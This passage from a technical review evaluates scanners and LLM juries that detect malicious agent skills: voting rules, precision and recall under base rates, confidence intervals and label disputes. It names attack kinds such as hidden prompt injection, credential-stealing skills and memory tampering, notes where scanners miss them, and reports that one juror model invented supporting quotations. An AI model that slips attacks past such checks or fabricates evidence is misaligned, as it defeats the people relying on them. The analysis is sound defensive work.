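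To predict a jury's accuracy, the researchers assumed that the chance of an error, *q*, varies from item to item. Most items fool almost no juror, and a few fool nearly all of them. For three jurors, the formulas are:

majority wrong = 3E(*q*²) − 2E(*q*³)

all three wrong = E(*q*³)

E stands for the average over all items, and *q* follows a beta distribution, whose shape depends on the correlation. For juries of repeated runs, this model's predictions were off by less than 2 percentage points. Applied to three jurors who each err on 10% of skills, it gives:

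| Error correlation | Where researchers measured a similar value | Majority wrong | All three wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (independent jurors) | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| 0.2 | Ten open-model judges, Hossain and colleagues | 6.2% | 1.1% |
| 0.39 | Nine models, Kohli | 8.1% | 2.7% |
| 0.56 | GPT, Claude and Grok, Hossain and colleagues | 9.1% | 4.5% |
| 0.95 | Repeated runs of Qwen3, Yang, Hou and Yang | 10.0% | 9.3% |

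With a correlation of 0.56 between jurors, a majority vote hardly improves on a single juror. Clearing a skill only if all three agree it is safe still cuts the miss rate from 10% to 4.5%, so SkillSieve's rule is a sensible choice for catching attacks even if its jurors aren't independent.

### Any vote, majority or unanimity

The drawback of such a rule is that it blocks more harmless skills. Suppose that three independent jurors each miss 10% of malicious skills and wrongly flag 10% of benign ones:

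| The hub blocks a skill if | Malicious skills missed | Benign skills blocked |
|---|---|---|
| any juror flags it | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| at least two jurors flag it | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| all three jurors flag it | 27.1% | 0.1% |

SkillSieve's final vote follows the any-vote rule, except that a person reviews skills with a single vote against them. Of the four such skills in the test, three were harmless. The fourth, grok-scraper, was malicious, and a simple majority would have cleared it. Jurors see only the skills that both Layer 1 and Layer 2 flag as suspicious, so SkillSieve blocks a skill only if every layer flags it.

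Ullah and Serwadda (2026), in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, tested how jury size affects the results of unanimous voting. Six open models wrote 492 database queries, then judged their own and one another's. The researchers tried every combination of the six as a jury, which accepted a query only if every member judged it correct. Larger juries accepted fewer wrong queries but also fewer correct ones, because each added member could veto a query. Results also varied considerably among juries of the same size, and those that included weaker models tended to do worse.

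Hubs could also treat whole scanners as jurors. *Context Matters* (2026) counts how many of five scanners flagged each of 27,111 skills from skills.sh. From these counts, the three rules would give:

| Rule | Skills flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of five scanners | 8,402 | 31.0% |
| At least three | 741 | 2.7% |
| All five | 33 | 0.1% |

The choice of rule changes the number of flagged skills by a factor of 250. The counts don't show which rule is best, because nobody has established which of these skills are malicious.

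Voting also assumes that the scanners detect the same thing, and often they don't. In *ClawHub Security Signals*, VirusTotal flagged 72.8% of the skills that ClawHub's final verdict called malicious, while SkillSpector flagged only 6.8%. Most of the skills SkillSpector flagged ended up with the milder verdict "suspicious". Requiring both scanners to agree would therefore let most of the malicious skills through. The result of a vote also depends on whether a "suspicious" label counts. According to *After the Party* (2026), an LLM scanner on ClawHub labelled 22,862 skills suspicious and only one malicious, so counting only "malicious" labels would discard nearly all its votes.

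A hub can combine an any-vote rule with a later check on the results. Gandhi and colleagues did this in their own scanner, where rules and an LLM examine every skill separately. A model then checks each finding against the files. They measured the effect on the same 556 cases:

| Configuration | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 68.2% | 27.7% |
| LLM alone | 94.2% | 6.9% |
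| Flagged by either | 96.5% | 33.5% |
| Flagged by either, then checked | 96.0% | 4.6% |

Adding the rules to the LLM caught a few more attacks but brought in almost all of the rules' false alarms. The final check removed most of these and lowered recall only slightly. The LLM reads every skill in this design, so the rules can't keep one from reaching it, but the cascade's main saving is lost. The rules were also nearly unnecessary, since the LLM and the final check reached 95.8% recall without them, at the same false positive rate.

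### Repeated runs and specialised judges

Cisco's consensus mode, described earlier, takes all its votes from one model. It keeps only the findings that most runs report, which reduces the effect of chance variation. If a model reports a certain finding in 80% of runs, and the runs vary independently, at least two of three runs will report it 90% of the time. But a finding that appears in only 20% of runs will be kept 10% of the time. Repetition makes the model's usual answer more stable, whether that answer is right or wrong, so an attack that the model recognises only occasionally becomes harder to catch.

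Voting on individual findings can also miss attacks that most of the models noticed. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), panels of models looked for faulty steps in chains of reasoning. The models often chose different steps, so few findings won a majority. Precision was 86% to 93%, but recall was only 38% to 63%. A skill scanner could have the same problem if one run reports the line that reads a file and another reports the line that uploads it.

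A jury of different models is more likely to correct one model's peculiarities than repeated runs of that model are. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (2026) has three small open models from different families decide by majority vote whether a malicious skill succeeded in exploiting an agent. In early runs, one of them invented supporting quotations for most of the successes it reported. Three runs of that model might well have agreed. The researchers now require every juror to quote at least one line of evidence, and they treat disagreement as a sign that a case is ambiguous.

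Beurer-Kellner and colleagues at Snyk use separate scanners for different threats, such as prompt injection, malicious code and suspicious downloads. Their engine combines customised LLM judges with fixed rules. A majority vote among the scanners would make little sense, because a skill that hides a prompt injection is dangerous even if it contains no malicious code and downloads nothing. It is more natural to act on any serious finding, but then the false alarms from each scanner add up. The three scanners for critical threats flagged 2.6%, 5.3% and 10.9% of ClawHub's skills, and 13.4% had at least one critical finding.

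Of the 76 skills that Snyk confirmed as malicious, two of those scanners detected all of them and the third detected 91%. These figures don't measure recall, because the researchers found the 76 skills by reviewing what their scanners had flagged. Any attack that all the scanners missed would not be in the set.

SkillSieve uses both approaches. In Layer 2, Kimi 2.5 answers four specialised questions, one for each sub-task, and in Layer 3 a jury of three other models answers one general question. The sub-tasks can reveal different aspects of an attack, but Kimi 2.5 may make the same mistake in all four answers, so Hou and Yang left it out of the jury.

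### Debate and replacement jurors

It is hard to tell how much a debate adds to a vote. Yang, Hou and Yang let pairs of models discuss their verdicts for up to three rounds. Accuracy rose by up to 32 percentage points when they paired a weak model with a much stronger one, and by at most 5 points when the models were similar in strength. Their software didn't save the models' full answers, and it recorded any unreadable first answer as a vote for option A. Some of the gain may therefore come from models giving a readable answer in a later round, and the researchers don't claim that discussion caused the gain.

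In four of the six panels in *Reasoning Jury*, deliberation did better than pooling all the jurors' findings, and in the other two it did worse. Most of the gain came from having several jurors read independently. SkillSieve's debate settled three of seven disagreements, too few to show whether debate improves the verdicts.

A jury's measured error rates, like a single scanner's, apply only to its current models. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) reports that Cisco's skill-scanner caught 98.3% of attacks at 63.2% precision with GPT-5.4, and 87.2% at 68.9% precision with Claude Sonnet 4.6. A newer or larger model isn't always a better judge. Yang, Hou and Yang found a clear gain when they replaced the smallest Qwen3 model with the next larger one, but no reliable difference between successive releases of MiniMax.

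*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends testing a new judge on a fixed set of examples from the same field before relying on its scores. If the new judge scores everything higher or lower, the user can adjust for the difference. If it ranks the examples differently, the old items need new scores. If its scores no longer separate good examples from bad ones, they are useless. For SkillSieve, replacing Kimi 2.5 would mean checking whether 0.4 is still the right threshold for Layer 2. Replacing a juror would mean measuring again how often all three jurors label the same attack safe.

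## How are precision and recall reported, and what do they mean at a hub?

Developers measure a scanner's precision and recall on a labelled corpus. A hub has a different mix of skills, usually with a far smaller share of attacks, so hub users can't rely on the published precision to judge how likely a warning is to be right. Scanners with similar published figures can also behave very differently, because their developers counted different things.

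### Four published claims

*Agent Skills in the Wild*, by Liu, Wang and colleagues, reports 86.7% precision and 82.5% recall for its detector, which combines static rules with LLM review. NVIDIA reports about 87% precision for SkillSpector with its LLM stage, but no recall. Hou and Yang report 91.2% precision and 94.5% recall for SkillSieve, their cascade with a jury.

*SkillVetBench* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) describes an LLM judge that reads a whole skill and labels it Benign, Suspicious or Malicious. The paper reports 100% recall and 100% specificity. Specificity is the share of benign skills that a scanner passes, so the judge's reported false positive rate was zero.

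| Detector | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | Test skills | Share to be flagged | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 86.7% | 82.5% | 5.8% | 200 | 31.5% | Vulnerable skills |
| SkillSpector with LLM stage | about 87% | not stated | not stated | not stated | not stated | not stated |
| SkillVetBench judge | 96% or 100% | 100% | 0% | 100 | 78% | Malicious skills |
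| SkillSieve | 91.2% | 94.5% | 1.5% | 390 | 14.1% | Malicious skills |

SkillVetBench's results contradict each other on precision. The count of verdicts shows no false alarms among 22 benign skills, which makes precision 100%, but the comparison with other scanners gives 96%. Since the judge caught all 78 attacks, a precision of 96% would mean three false alarms, or 14% of the benign skills. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues also compared four models as judges on the labelled skills. The models detected between 35% and 95% of the attacks, so none matched the earlier result of catching every attack.

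### Where SkillSpector's 87% comes from

NVIDIA doesn't describe a test behind its 87% figure. Help Net Security, a news site, repeats the figure as the project's own estimate and doesn't mention a test either. But NVIDIA names *Agent Skills in the Wild* as SkillSpector's research background, and that study reported 86.7% precision, which rounds to 87%.

Other details point to the study as the source. SkillSpector's list of patterns includes all 14 from the study, under the same names and codes. NVIDIA describes a static stage with high recall and moderate precision, followed by an LLM stage that improves precision to about 87%. In the study, static patterns alone had a precision of 71.4% and a recall of 91.2%. The LLM review raised precision to 86.7% but lowered recall to 82.5%, a drop that NVIDIA's documentation doesn't mention. The connection is a strong inference, but NVIDIA doesn't confirm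 it.

If the inference is right, the 87% was measured on a different program from SkillSpector. The study's detector looked for 14 patterns and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the review, while SkillSpector looks for 64 patterns and its default models are all newer. The study's detector was also meant to flag skills that are merely careless, so the 87% isn't the share of flagged skills that are attacks.

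SkillSpector with GPT-5.4 had a similar precision, 86.4%, in independent tests by Yang and colleagues, but that was because 60% of their test skills were malicious, compared with 31.5% vulnerable ones in the study. It wrongly flagged 22.2% of the benign skills, almost four times the study's 5.8%. With the same error rates and the study's share of vulnerable skills, its precision would have been 66%.

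### Choices that change the figures

Developers can calculate precision per finding or per skill. Suppose a scanner reports ten correct findings on one malicious skill and one false finding on each of five harmless skills. Ten of the 15 findings are correct, a precision of 67%, but only one of the six flagged skills is malicious, a precision of 17%. A hub that decides about whole skills needs the per-skill figure, though a person who reads the reports line by line may care more about the per-finding figure.

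Counting by skill can also hide a detector's mistakes. In the test by Liu, Wang and colleagues, many of the 63 vulnerable skills had several problems, for a total of 142 category labels. The overall figures count such a skill as caught if the detector finds any one of its problems. Recall by category was 78.4% for prompt injection and 86.7% for sending data out, but the groups are too small to establish a real difference.

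Precision depends even more on what counts as a hit. Liu, Wang and colleagues scanned 31,132 skills and reviewed the 87 that looked most dangerous, with signs such as scrambled code or stolen credentials. They found clear indications of malicious intent in 23, or 26%. The others could have been malicious or careless. If only malicious skills count as hits, precision could be as low as 26% even among these 87. Excluding skills for security testing raises the detector's precision from 86.7% to 90.6%.

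A recall figure also depends on which verdicts count as catching an attack. SkillVetBench's judge labelled all nine skills that tamper with an agent's memory "Suspicious or Malicious", and its perfect recall counts either label as a detection. A hub that let suspicious skills through with a warning would block a smaller share of attacks than that recall figure.

Recall also depends on how failed scans are counted. Counting skillscan-security's 53 failed scans as misses lowers its recall from 85.1% to 80.0%, but if a hub rejected whatever it couldn't scan, recall would be 86.0%. Rejecting unscannable skills could affect many honest authors. SkillSieve's first layer failed to parse 3.3% of the ClawHub archive, and 6.1% of the evaluations on SkillVetBench's public leaderboard ended in an error.

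Precision also rises when attacks make up a larger share of the test set. ClawVet, an open-source scanner that mainly matches text patterns, had a precision of 16% in Hou and Yang's test and 100% in SkillVetBench. In Hou and Yang's test, 14% of the skills were malicious, and ClawVet caught 52.7% of them while flagging 44.8% of the benign ones. With the same error rates, its precision on SkillVetBench, where 78% of the skills are malicious, would be about 81%. The larger share of malicious skills therefore accounts for most of the difference, and the rest must have another cause, such as a different block rule, a different version or easier benign skills.

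A scanner's precision can stay nearly the same while its false positive rate changes greatly, as SkillSieve's results suggest. In its developers' test, its precision was 91.2%, its recall 94.5% and its false positive rate 1.5%. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues measured 90% precision and 85% recall on 78 malicious and 22 benign skills, which implies seven false alarms, a false positive rate of 32%. The 32% may be wrong, because it relies on the same comparison that contradicts the judge's own verdict counts.

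F1 also depends on the class ratio. A program that flags every skill has a recall of 100%, and its precision equals the share of malicious skills in the test set. On the 1,477 skills used by Yang and colleagues, such a program would have an F1 of 0.75. Skillscan-security's F1 of 0.771 is barely better. On Hou and Yang's 390 skills, flagging everything would give an F1 of only 0.25. An F1 therefore means little without the class ratio.

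### Four contested skills

Every figure in SkillSieve's results depends on how Hou and Yang count the four skills that its jury left for a person to review. They count all four as flagged but identify only grok-scraper as malicious, which implies that the other three are benign.

On that assumption, SkillSieve's published result consists of 52 attacks caught, 3 missed and 5 false alarms. If the four contested skills count as safe, the scanner catches 51 attacks, misses 4 and raises 2 false alarms:

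precision = 51 / (51 + 2) ≈ 96.2%

recall = 51 / (51 + 4) ≈ 92.7%

A tester could also leave the contested skills out, as many benchmarks do with unclear cases:

| The four contested skills | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as flagged (published) | 91.2% | 94.5% | 1.5% | 0.929 | 0.939 |
| Count as safe | 96.2% | 92.7% | 0.6% | 0.944 | 0.934 |
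| Left out | 96.2% | 94.4% | 0.6% | 0.953 | 0.948 |

F2 is a variant of F1 that gives recall more weight. Writing both in terms of counts shows how they treat errors:

F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + false alarms + missed)

F2 = 5 × caught / (5 × caught + false alarms + 4 × missed)

A missed attack lowers F1 as much as one false alarm, but it lowers F2 as much as four. Counting the contested skills as safe gives a higher F1, because it removes three false alarms and adds only one missed attack, but holding them gives a higher F2. Hou and Yang report F2 alongside F1 because they consider a missed attack worse than a false alarm.

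Leaving the skills out gives the highest F1 and F2, but it doesn't improve the scanner. A hub can't leave them out because it has to publish, reject or review each one.

### How much a small test can show

A scanner tested on other skills of the same kind would get somewhat different results by chance. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range of true rates that fit the observed count reasonably well. The intervals below use the Wilson method, which works well for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%:

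| Result | Count | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Liu, Wang and colleagues: precision | 52 of 60 | 76–93% |
| Liu, Wang and colleagues: recall | 52 of 63 | 71–90% |
| SkillVetBench judge: recall | 78 of 78 | 95–100% |
| SkillVetBench judge: false positive rate | 0 of 22 | 0–15% |
| SkillSieve: precision | 52 of 57 | 81–96% |
| SkillSieve: recall | 52 of 55 | 85–98% |
| SkillSieve: false positive rate | 5 of 335 | 0.6–3.4% |

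When a scanner raises no false alarms on *n* benign skills, the upper end of the interval has a simple formula:

upper limit = 1.96² / (*n* + 1.96²) = 3.84 / (22 + 3.84) ≈ 15%

A judge that wrongly flags one benign skill in ten would still flag none of the 22 about 10% of the time. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues give the same limits for their results and say that 100 labelled skills are too few to certify perfection. In their abstract, they report only the perfect counts.

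Liu, Wang and colleagues report much narrower intervals of 86.7% ± 4.7 points for precision and 82.5% ± 5.3 points for recall. These widths match a calculation that uses all 200 test skills. But precision is measured on only the 60 skills the detector flagged, and recall on only the 63 vulnerable ones, so the intervals should be nearly twice as wide.

Confidence intervals account only for random sampling error, not for wrong labels or for a threshold that the developers chose using the test skills, as Hou and Yang did for SkillSieve's first layer.

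### From a test set to a hub

Recall and the false positive rate each describe one class of skills, so neither depends directly on how many skills are malicious. Together with the prevalence, they determine the precision at a hub. Suppose that a hub has *N* skills and a share π of them is malicious. A scanner with recall *r* and false positive rate *f* then flags:

*r* × π × *N* malicious skills

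*f* × (1 − π) × *N* benign skills

Precision is the malicious share of everything flagged, so *N* cancels out:

precision = *r*π / (*r*π + *f*(1 − π))

Estimates of prevalence differ enormously. Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380 from two public collections, or 0.16%. (A later section examines whether all 157 are malicious.) Koi's count on ClawHub during the ClawHavoc campaign, 341 of 2,857, amounts to 11.9%. Both counts leave out any attacks that the researchers missed. With SkillSieve's published rates, the two populations would produce these results:

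| | 157 malicious in 98,380 | 341 malicious in 2,857 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills flagged | 148 | 322 |
| Malicious skills missed | 9 | 19 |
| Benign skills flagged | 1,466 | 38 |
| Precision | about 9% | about 90% |

With the same error rates, nine in ten of SkillSieve's warnings would be correct at the higher prevalence, but only one in ten at the lower. A clean result would be less reliable at the higher prevalence, where about one in 130 of the skills it passes would be malicious, compared with about one in 11,000 at the lower.

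The 9% precision estimate is uncertain. At the lower prevalence, precision would be about 19% if SkillSieve's actual false positive rate were 0.6%, the lower end of its confidence interval, and about 4% if the rate were 3.4%, the upper end.

The scanners that Yang and colleagues tested would do worse, because they flag more benign skills:

| Scanner | Precision in its test | At 11.9% prevalence | At 0.16% prevalence |
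|---|---|---|---|
| SkillSieve | 91.2% | 90% | 9% |
| skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 | 95.7% | 67% | 2.3% |
| AI-Infra-Guard with GPT-5.4 | 93.8% | 58% | 1.6% |
| skill-scanner with Qwen3.6 | 88.9% | 42% | 0.8% |
| SkillSpector with GPT-5.4 | 86.4% | 37% | 0.7% |

Skill-vetter had higher precision than SkillSieve in testing, but its precision at the lower prevalence would be only a quarter of SkillSieve's. Its test set had a much larger share of attacks, which raised its precision despite a false positive rate four times as high as SkillSieve's. The two teams used different skills, so this comparison doesn't prove that SkillSieve is the better scanner.

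A scanner with no false positives in testing may still have low precision at a hub. ClawHub-Mod flagged none of the 591 benign skills in the tests, but its actual false positive rate could be 0.6%. If so, its precision at the lower prevalence would be about 2%, since it catches only 7.4% of attacks.

The formula also shows what a hub would need. For a precision of 50%, the scanner must flag as many malicious skills as benign ones, so at the lower prevalence and with SkillSieve's recall:

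*f* = *r*π / (1 − π) = 0.945 × 157 / 98,223 ≈ 0.15%

For a precision of 50%, the scanner could wrongly flag at most about one benign skill in 660, a tenth of SkillSieve's measured rate. For a precision of 90%, the limit is about one in 6,000.

Better recall can't solve this problem, because even if SkillSieve caught every attack, its precision at the lower prevalence would rise only from 9.2% to 9.7%. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Stefan Axelsson made the same argument about systems that monitor computers for signs of a break-in. He reasoned that because break-ins are a tiny fraction of the activity such a system monitors, its usefulness depends above all on how well it avoids false alarms.

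Showing that a scanner is good enough takes a large test. Even if the scanner raised no false alarms, a tester would need about 2,560 benign skills to bring the upper end of the confidence interval for its false-alarm rate down to 0.15%. None of the test sets in the table of claims has more than 335 benign skills.

### What ClawHub's warnings can mean

Yang and colleagues collected the audit reports that ClawHub publishes, 84,560 from SkillSpector and 83,473 from AI-Infra-Guard. Both scanners raise an alarm on a large share of the hub's skills:

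| Share of audited skills | SkillSpector | AI-Infra-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| At least one finding rated LOW or higher | 91.4% | 55.2% |
| At least one finding rated HIGH or higher | 50.4% | 28.0% |
| Recommendation not to install | 45.8% | (gives no recommendation) |

SkillSpector thus advised against installing about 38,700 skills. The advice alone doesn't block a skill, but users can read it.

The number of warnings alone limits their precision. Even if SkillSpector flagged every malicious skill, the flagged skills couldn't contain more attacks than the whole hub does:

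precision ≤ prevalence / share of skills flagged

If 11.9% of ClawHub's skills were malicious, at most 26% of the warnings could be right. If 0.16% were malicious, at most 0.35% of the warnings could be right, or about one in 290. Because 45.8% of skills have the warning, a skill with it can be at most 2.2 times (1 / 0.458) as likely to be malicious as a skill picked at random, at any prevalence.

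The share of flagged skills also suggests that SkillSpector raises more false alarms at the hub than in tests. A standard correction, named after Rogan and Gladen, estimates prevalence from the share of items that an imperfect test flags:

prevalence = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

Liu, Wang and colleagues applied it to their detector, which had flagged 26.1% of skills, and got a corrected estimate of 26.5% for vulnerable skills. Applying it to ClawHub, with the rates that Yang and colleagues measured for SkillSpector with GPT-5.4, gives:

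(0.458 − 0.222) / (0.942 − 0.222) ≈ 0.33

If SkillSpector's false positive rate on ClawHub were 22.2%, about a third of the hub's skills, or 28,000, would have to be malicious to explain the number of warnings. That is far more than any count of confirmed attacks, so the false positive rate there is probably much higher. If 11.9% of the skills were malicious and SkillSpector caught all of them, it would have flagged 38% of the benign skills too.

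This may be partly because a hub has many of the risky and suspicious skills that Yang and colleagues left out of their test, and because SkillSpector checks for insecure practices as well as attacks. ClawHub may also run SkillSpector with a different model or version.

SkillVetBench shows a similar gap between test skills and real ones. Its judge flagged none of the 22 benign test skills, but Hossain, Puppala and colleagues count 39.2% of 1,299 evaluations on the public leaderboard as "vulnerable". The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the leaderboard uses a risk score instead of the judge's verdict and includes results from several models. The default model flagged 30.5% of the skills it judged, and a larger model from the same family flagged 79.2%, though they may not have judged the same skills.

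### Who pays for the errors

A false alarm mainly hurts an honest author, whose skill loses users or never appears on the hub. It also takes up reviewers' time and deprives users of a tool they might have wanted. A missed attack hurts the people who install the skill, and the damage grows with the number of installs. Liu, Wang and colleagues describe a backup skill that secretly collected passwords and keys and had been downloaded 2,847 times. Missing a skill like this lowers recall by the same amount as missing a malicious skill that nobody installs.

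Frequent false alarms can also help attacks succeed. If nearly half of all skills have a warning and most of the flagged skills are harmless, users have good reason to ignore warnings, including correct ones.

At the lower prevalence, SkillSieve would block 1,466 benign skills to stop 148 attacks, or about ten for each attack. Automatic blocking is then worthwhile only if a missed attack does more than about ten times as much damage as a wrongly blocked skill. That seems plausible for a skill that steals passwords from hundreds of people. If a hub blocked every skill that SkillSpector advises against, it would block at least 286 benign skills for each attack stopped at the same prevalence. F1 weights missed attacks and wrongly blocked skills equally, and F2 weights missed attacks four times as heavily, so neither score suits a hub unless the damage from each kind of error happens to match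 those weights.

False alarms do less harm when a company scans its own skills. NVIDIA uses SkillSpector's results to block or repair risky skills before publishing them. A false alarm takes up some staff time, but the staff know the skill's purpose and can correct the flagged line. A strict blocking rule makes sense there, though at a public hub it would reject thousands of strangers' skills.

A precision of 9% is also much more useful for choosing skills for human review than for rejecting them automatically. SkillSieve would flag about 1,614 of the 98,380 skills. At 15 to 30 minutes each, reviewing them would take about 400 to 800 hours, compared with at least 24,600 hours for the whole collection. Reviewing every ClawHub skill that SkillSpector advised against would take 9,700 to 19,400 hours.

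The contested skills would make up more than half of SkillSieve's review queue. If the rates from the test held, the jury would disagree in this way on about 880 benign skills and three malicious ones. Reviewing them all would take 220 to 440 hours, and the extra recall would stop about three more attacks. This estimate is very rough because it rests on four test skills. Whether the extra recall justifies the work depends on how many people would install the malicious skills and what they would lose.

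## How reliable are the labels in the test sets?

Precision and recall figures are only as reliable as the labels on the test skills. If a tester wrongly labels a harmless skill malicious, a scanner that correctly passes it will have a lower measured recall. Liu and colleagues confirmed 157 skills as malicious in early 2026, but when Yang and colleagues later reviewed the same skills, they agreed that 95 were malicious.

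### How 157 skills got their labels

Liu and colleagues collected 98,380 skills from skills.rest and SkillsMP. They used regular expressions and an LLM to search for 14 suspicious patterns and found at least one in 4,287 skills. They then ran each of these skills in an isolated container for up to 60 seconds, with fake access keys as bait, and recorded its network connections and file access. In 762 cases they observed suspicious behavior, such as a fake key leaving the machine or the skill contacting an undocumented address.

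Two of the researchers read the logs and code for all 762 skills. They called a skill malicious only if both independently rated that verdict at least "probable", and 157 skills met this standard. The two agreed 94.5% of the time. The sites later removed all 157 skills, which the researchers regard as independent confirmation. The removals are weaker evidence than a second review, because a site has little reason to keep a skill that security researchers have reported as malware.

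### What the second review changed

Yang and colleagues got the files from the first team and sorted them with the grid of intent and harm described earlier:

| New label | Skills | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 95 | 60.5% |
| Benign | 34 | 21.7% |
| Risky or suspicious | 28 | 17.8% |

Part of this gap comes from different definitions. Two of the six behaviours in Liu and colleagues' definition also occur in legitimate skills: running code from an outside source, and having functions that the description doesn't mention. The verdict therefore often depends on what a reviewer infers about the author. The first team had to label each skill malicious or benign, while the second could call a skill suspicious if its author's intent was unclear, or risky if it was legitimate but could do damage. So the two teams may have agreed on the facts of these 28 skills and still labelled them differently.

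Differences between the two teams' definitions of "malicious" account for at most 28 of the 62 disputed labels, or 45%. The other 34 skills were labeled benign, meaning they had legitimate intent and no identified harm, and neither team's definition makes such a skill malicious. At least one team must have misjudged each of them.

It's harder to say which team was wrong about the 34, because Yang and colleagues don't discuss them one by one. The first team had records of what each skill did in January. If a server delivered malware then and has since gone offline, someone reading the files later would see only an ordinary download command. But the first team may have been wrong, because legitimate software also contacts undocumented addresses, and the team's reviewers knew that every skill they reviewed had already raised two alarms. The second team reports no agreement rate for its reviewers.

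*MalSkillBench* had a similar problem. Two security researchers had checked its 703 malicious skills from public hubs. After removing copies, Yang and colleagues reviewed the remaining 193 and confirmed 148 (77%) as malicious. They judged 19 benign and 26 risky or suspicious. Both original teams were reviewing skills that somebody already suspected, which may have made them too ready to confirm the suspicion.

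Two reviewers who share a definition and read the same logs can make the same mistakes, so high agreement within a team doesn't show that its labels are correct. In this case, the first two reviewers agreed on 94.5% of skills, but a different team confirmed only 60.5% of their malicious labels.

The definition also affects estimates of how common attacks are. Counting 95 skills as malicious lowers their share of the collection from 0.16% to 0.10%. But Liu and colleagues also reviewed a random 413 of the 4,130 candidates they hadn't confirmed, and classed 93.2% as dormant malware whose trigger didn't occur within 60 seconds. If the same proportion held for all 4,130, there would be about 3,850 more malicious skills, and the share would rise to about 4%. This estimate is doubtful because nobody observed the harmful behaviour and because, according to the same paper, most of the 605 skills that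 raised an alarm when run but weren't confirmed as malicious on review were harmless tools.

### A test without the hard cases

Liu and colleagues measured the 99.6% precision in a separate test on 150 malicious and 150 benign skills. They drew the malicious skills at random from the 157 they had confirmed. They drew the benign ones from the 94,093 skills that had matched none of the static patterns, and replaced 12 that two reviewers disagreed about.

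The pipeline had therefore already classified every skill in the test. The benign skills had matched no pattern, so it had cleared them at the first step without running them, and it had flagged all the malicious ones. A second pass could give a different result only if the LLM or the container behaved differently, so the test mostly measures whether the pipeline gives the same results twice.

The test set left out the hard cases. Password managers and penetration-testing tools often match the patterns, so they were among the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates, which were excluded from the benign half. The malicious half could not include attacks that matched no pattern or did nothing within a minute.

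The team's own counts give a tougher measure. The automatic stages flagged 762 skills in the full collection, and the reviewers confirmed 157:

157 / 762 ≈ 20.6%

With the second team's labels, the figure is 95 / 762, or 12.5%. The human reviewers did most of the sorting of attacks from harmless tools.

The precision also seems to be miscalculated. The researchers split the 300 skills into five groups and report an average of 0.6 false alarms per group, or three in total. Even if the pipeline caught all 150 attacks, its precision would be 150 / 153, or 98.0%. Treating 0.6 as the total number of false alarms would give 99.6%.

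Liu and colleagues describe their precision as a 90-fold improvement on the best static scanner, which reached at most 1.1%, but the two figures come from different sets of skills. In a test where half the skills are malicious, a scanner that catches every attack can't have a precision below 50%, so the 1.1% must come from a collection with far fewer attacks. On the full collection, their own precision was 20.6%, about 19 times the static scanner's. That is still a large improvement, and it supports their main argument that running a skill reveals much that pattern matching can't.

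### What relabelling and exclusion do to a score

A scanner that matched the second team's labels perfectly would flag 95 of the 157 skills. If it were scored against the original labels, it would appear to miss about two fifths of the attacks.

Real scanners are affected unevenly. The next table covers the 129 skills that Yang and colleagues kept, with counts worked out from their published recall and F1. The last column shows what recall would have been if the 34 benign skills had kept their old label:

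| Scanner | Malicious flagged (of 95) | Benign flagged (of 34) | Recall, new labels | Recall, old labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillSpector, static | 91 | 4 | 95.8% | 73.6% |
| skill-scanner with Qwen3.6 | 87 | 14 | 91.6% | 78.3% |
| skill-vetter with DeepSeek-V4 | 86 | 8 | 90.5% | 72.9% |
| AI-Infra-Guard with GPT-5.4 | 45 | 12 | 47.4% | 44.2% |

Skill-scanner ranks first under the old labels, but SkillSpector ranks first under the new ones. Fourteen of skill-scanner's verdicts count as correct under the old labels but as false alarms under the new ones.

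The table also offers some support for the second review. SkillSpector's fixed rules flagged 96% of the skills that the reviewers left labeled as malicious and 12% of those they cleared. If the reviewers had sorted the skills arbitrarily, the two rates would be similar. The gap shows that the two groups differ in content, but not whether they differ in malice.

Leaving out unclear cases has a separate effect. Yang and colleagues excluded the risky and suspicious skills because the scanners have no matching categories. Across the two sets of real skills, that removed 54 of 350. Skill-scanner with Qwen3.6 caught 235 of the 243 malicious skills that remained and flagged 22 of the 53 benign ones, for a precision of 91.4% and a recall of 96.7%. Nobody has published its verdicts on the other 54, but they set limits:

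| If the 54 excluded skills | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| stay out of the test | 91.4% | 96.7% |
| count as harmless and the scanner flags them all | 75.6% | 96.7% |
| count as malicious and the scanner flags none | 91.4% | 79.1% |

A hub has to decide about such skills, so its results would fall somewhere between these extremes. The 22 false alarms also show how much the false-alarm rate depends on the choice of benign skills. They amount to 42% of the 53 benign skills in these two sets, compared with 17.8% across all seven datasets. All 53 had once been labeled malicious, so they look more like attacks than ordinary skills do.

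### When one attack counts hundreds of times

Before their review, Yang and colleagues removed exact copies by comparing the paths and contents of the files in each skill. This reduced the number of real malicious skills in *MalSkillBench* from 703 to 193, and the number of real skills in another benchmark, SkillTrustBench, from 37 to 2.

So much repetition is possible because a few attackers published most of the skills. Two accounts supplied 569 of the 703, and 609 skills have the same purpose, to install malware. *MalSkillBench* reports recall separately for the four behaviours with at least 15 examples. A plain average of those four rates shows how a scanner does when the largest group no longer dominates:

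| Scanner | Recall on all 703 | Average over four behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| skill-scanner with an LLM | 98.2% | 87.6% |
| VirusTotal | 87.9% | 33.0% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 74.0% | 77.8% |

VirusTotal caught 99.3% of the skills that install malware but only 9.1% of those that steal credentials, so its high overall recall comes almost entirely from one kind of attack. That recall is somewhat useful to a hub that is in the middle of such a campaign and needs to block every copy. But we can infer little from it about how VirusTotal would handle a different attack, and because so many of the 703 skills are copies, they are much weaker evidence than 703 independent ones.

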